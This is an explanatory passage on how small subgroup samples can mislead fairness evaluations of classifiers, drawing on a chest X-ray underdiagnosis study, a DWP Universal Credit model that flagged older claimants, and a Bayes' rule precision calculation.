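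Small samples can also mislead when the result looks clear. If 20 members of a group are flagged and none has the condition, measured precision is zero, but true precision could be as high as about 15%. For this reason, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out subgroups with 15 or fewer members. In one of their collections, unlike the others, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, which the researchers suggest may be partly due to small numbers. The test data included only 37 images labelled "no finding" from patients over 80.

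Combining characteristics quickly makes groups small. The two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic groups and three types of insurance in the chest X-ray study make 180 combinations. Native American patients supplied about 0.3% of the images in the collection that recorded race, or roughly 1,100. If those images were spread evenly over the 30 combinations of sex, age and insurance, each combination would have fewer than 40, and only some of those images would be available for testing.

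People can also dismiss a real disparity because the numbers are small. DWP advises caution about its figure for people aged 66 and over, who account for only 0.1% of the requests it analysed. The model flagged them 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and the difference was statistically significant in DWP's own test. The exact ratio is uncertain, but chance doesn't explain a gap that large. Few people over 65 can claim Universal Credit, and most who do qualify through a younger partner or have moved from an older benefit, so the model may be flagging them for their unusual circumstances.

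Sometimes other data can make up for a small sample. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people from the 2% group finds 200 with the condition, so the base rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. If studies of the whole population have established the classifier's true and false positive rates, Bayes' rule gives a precision between 12% and 16% for the group. The whole range is below a break-even risk of 20%, so the group would be better off without the classifier. This calculation assumes that the true and false positive rates are the same in this group as in everyone else, and testing that assumption would require the follow-up data that the small study lacked.
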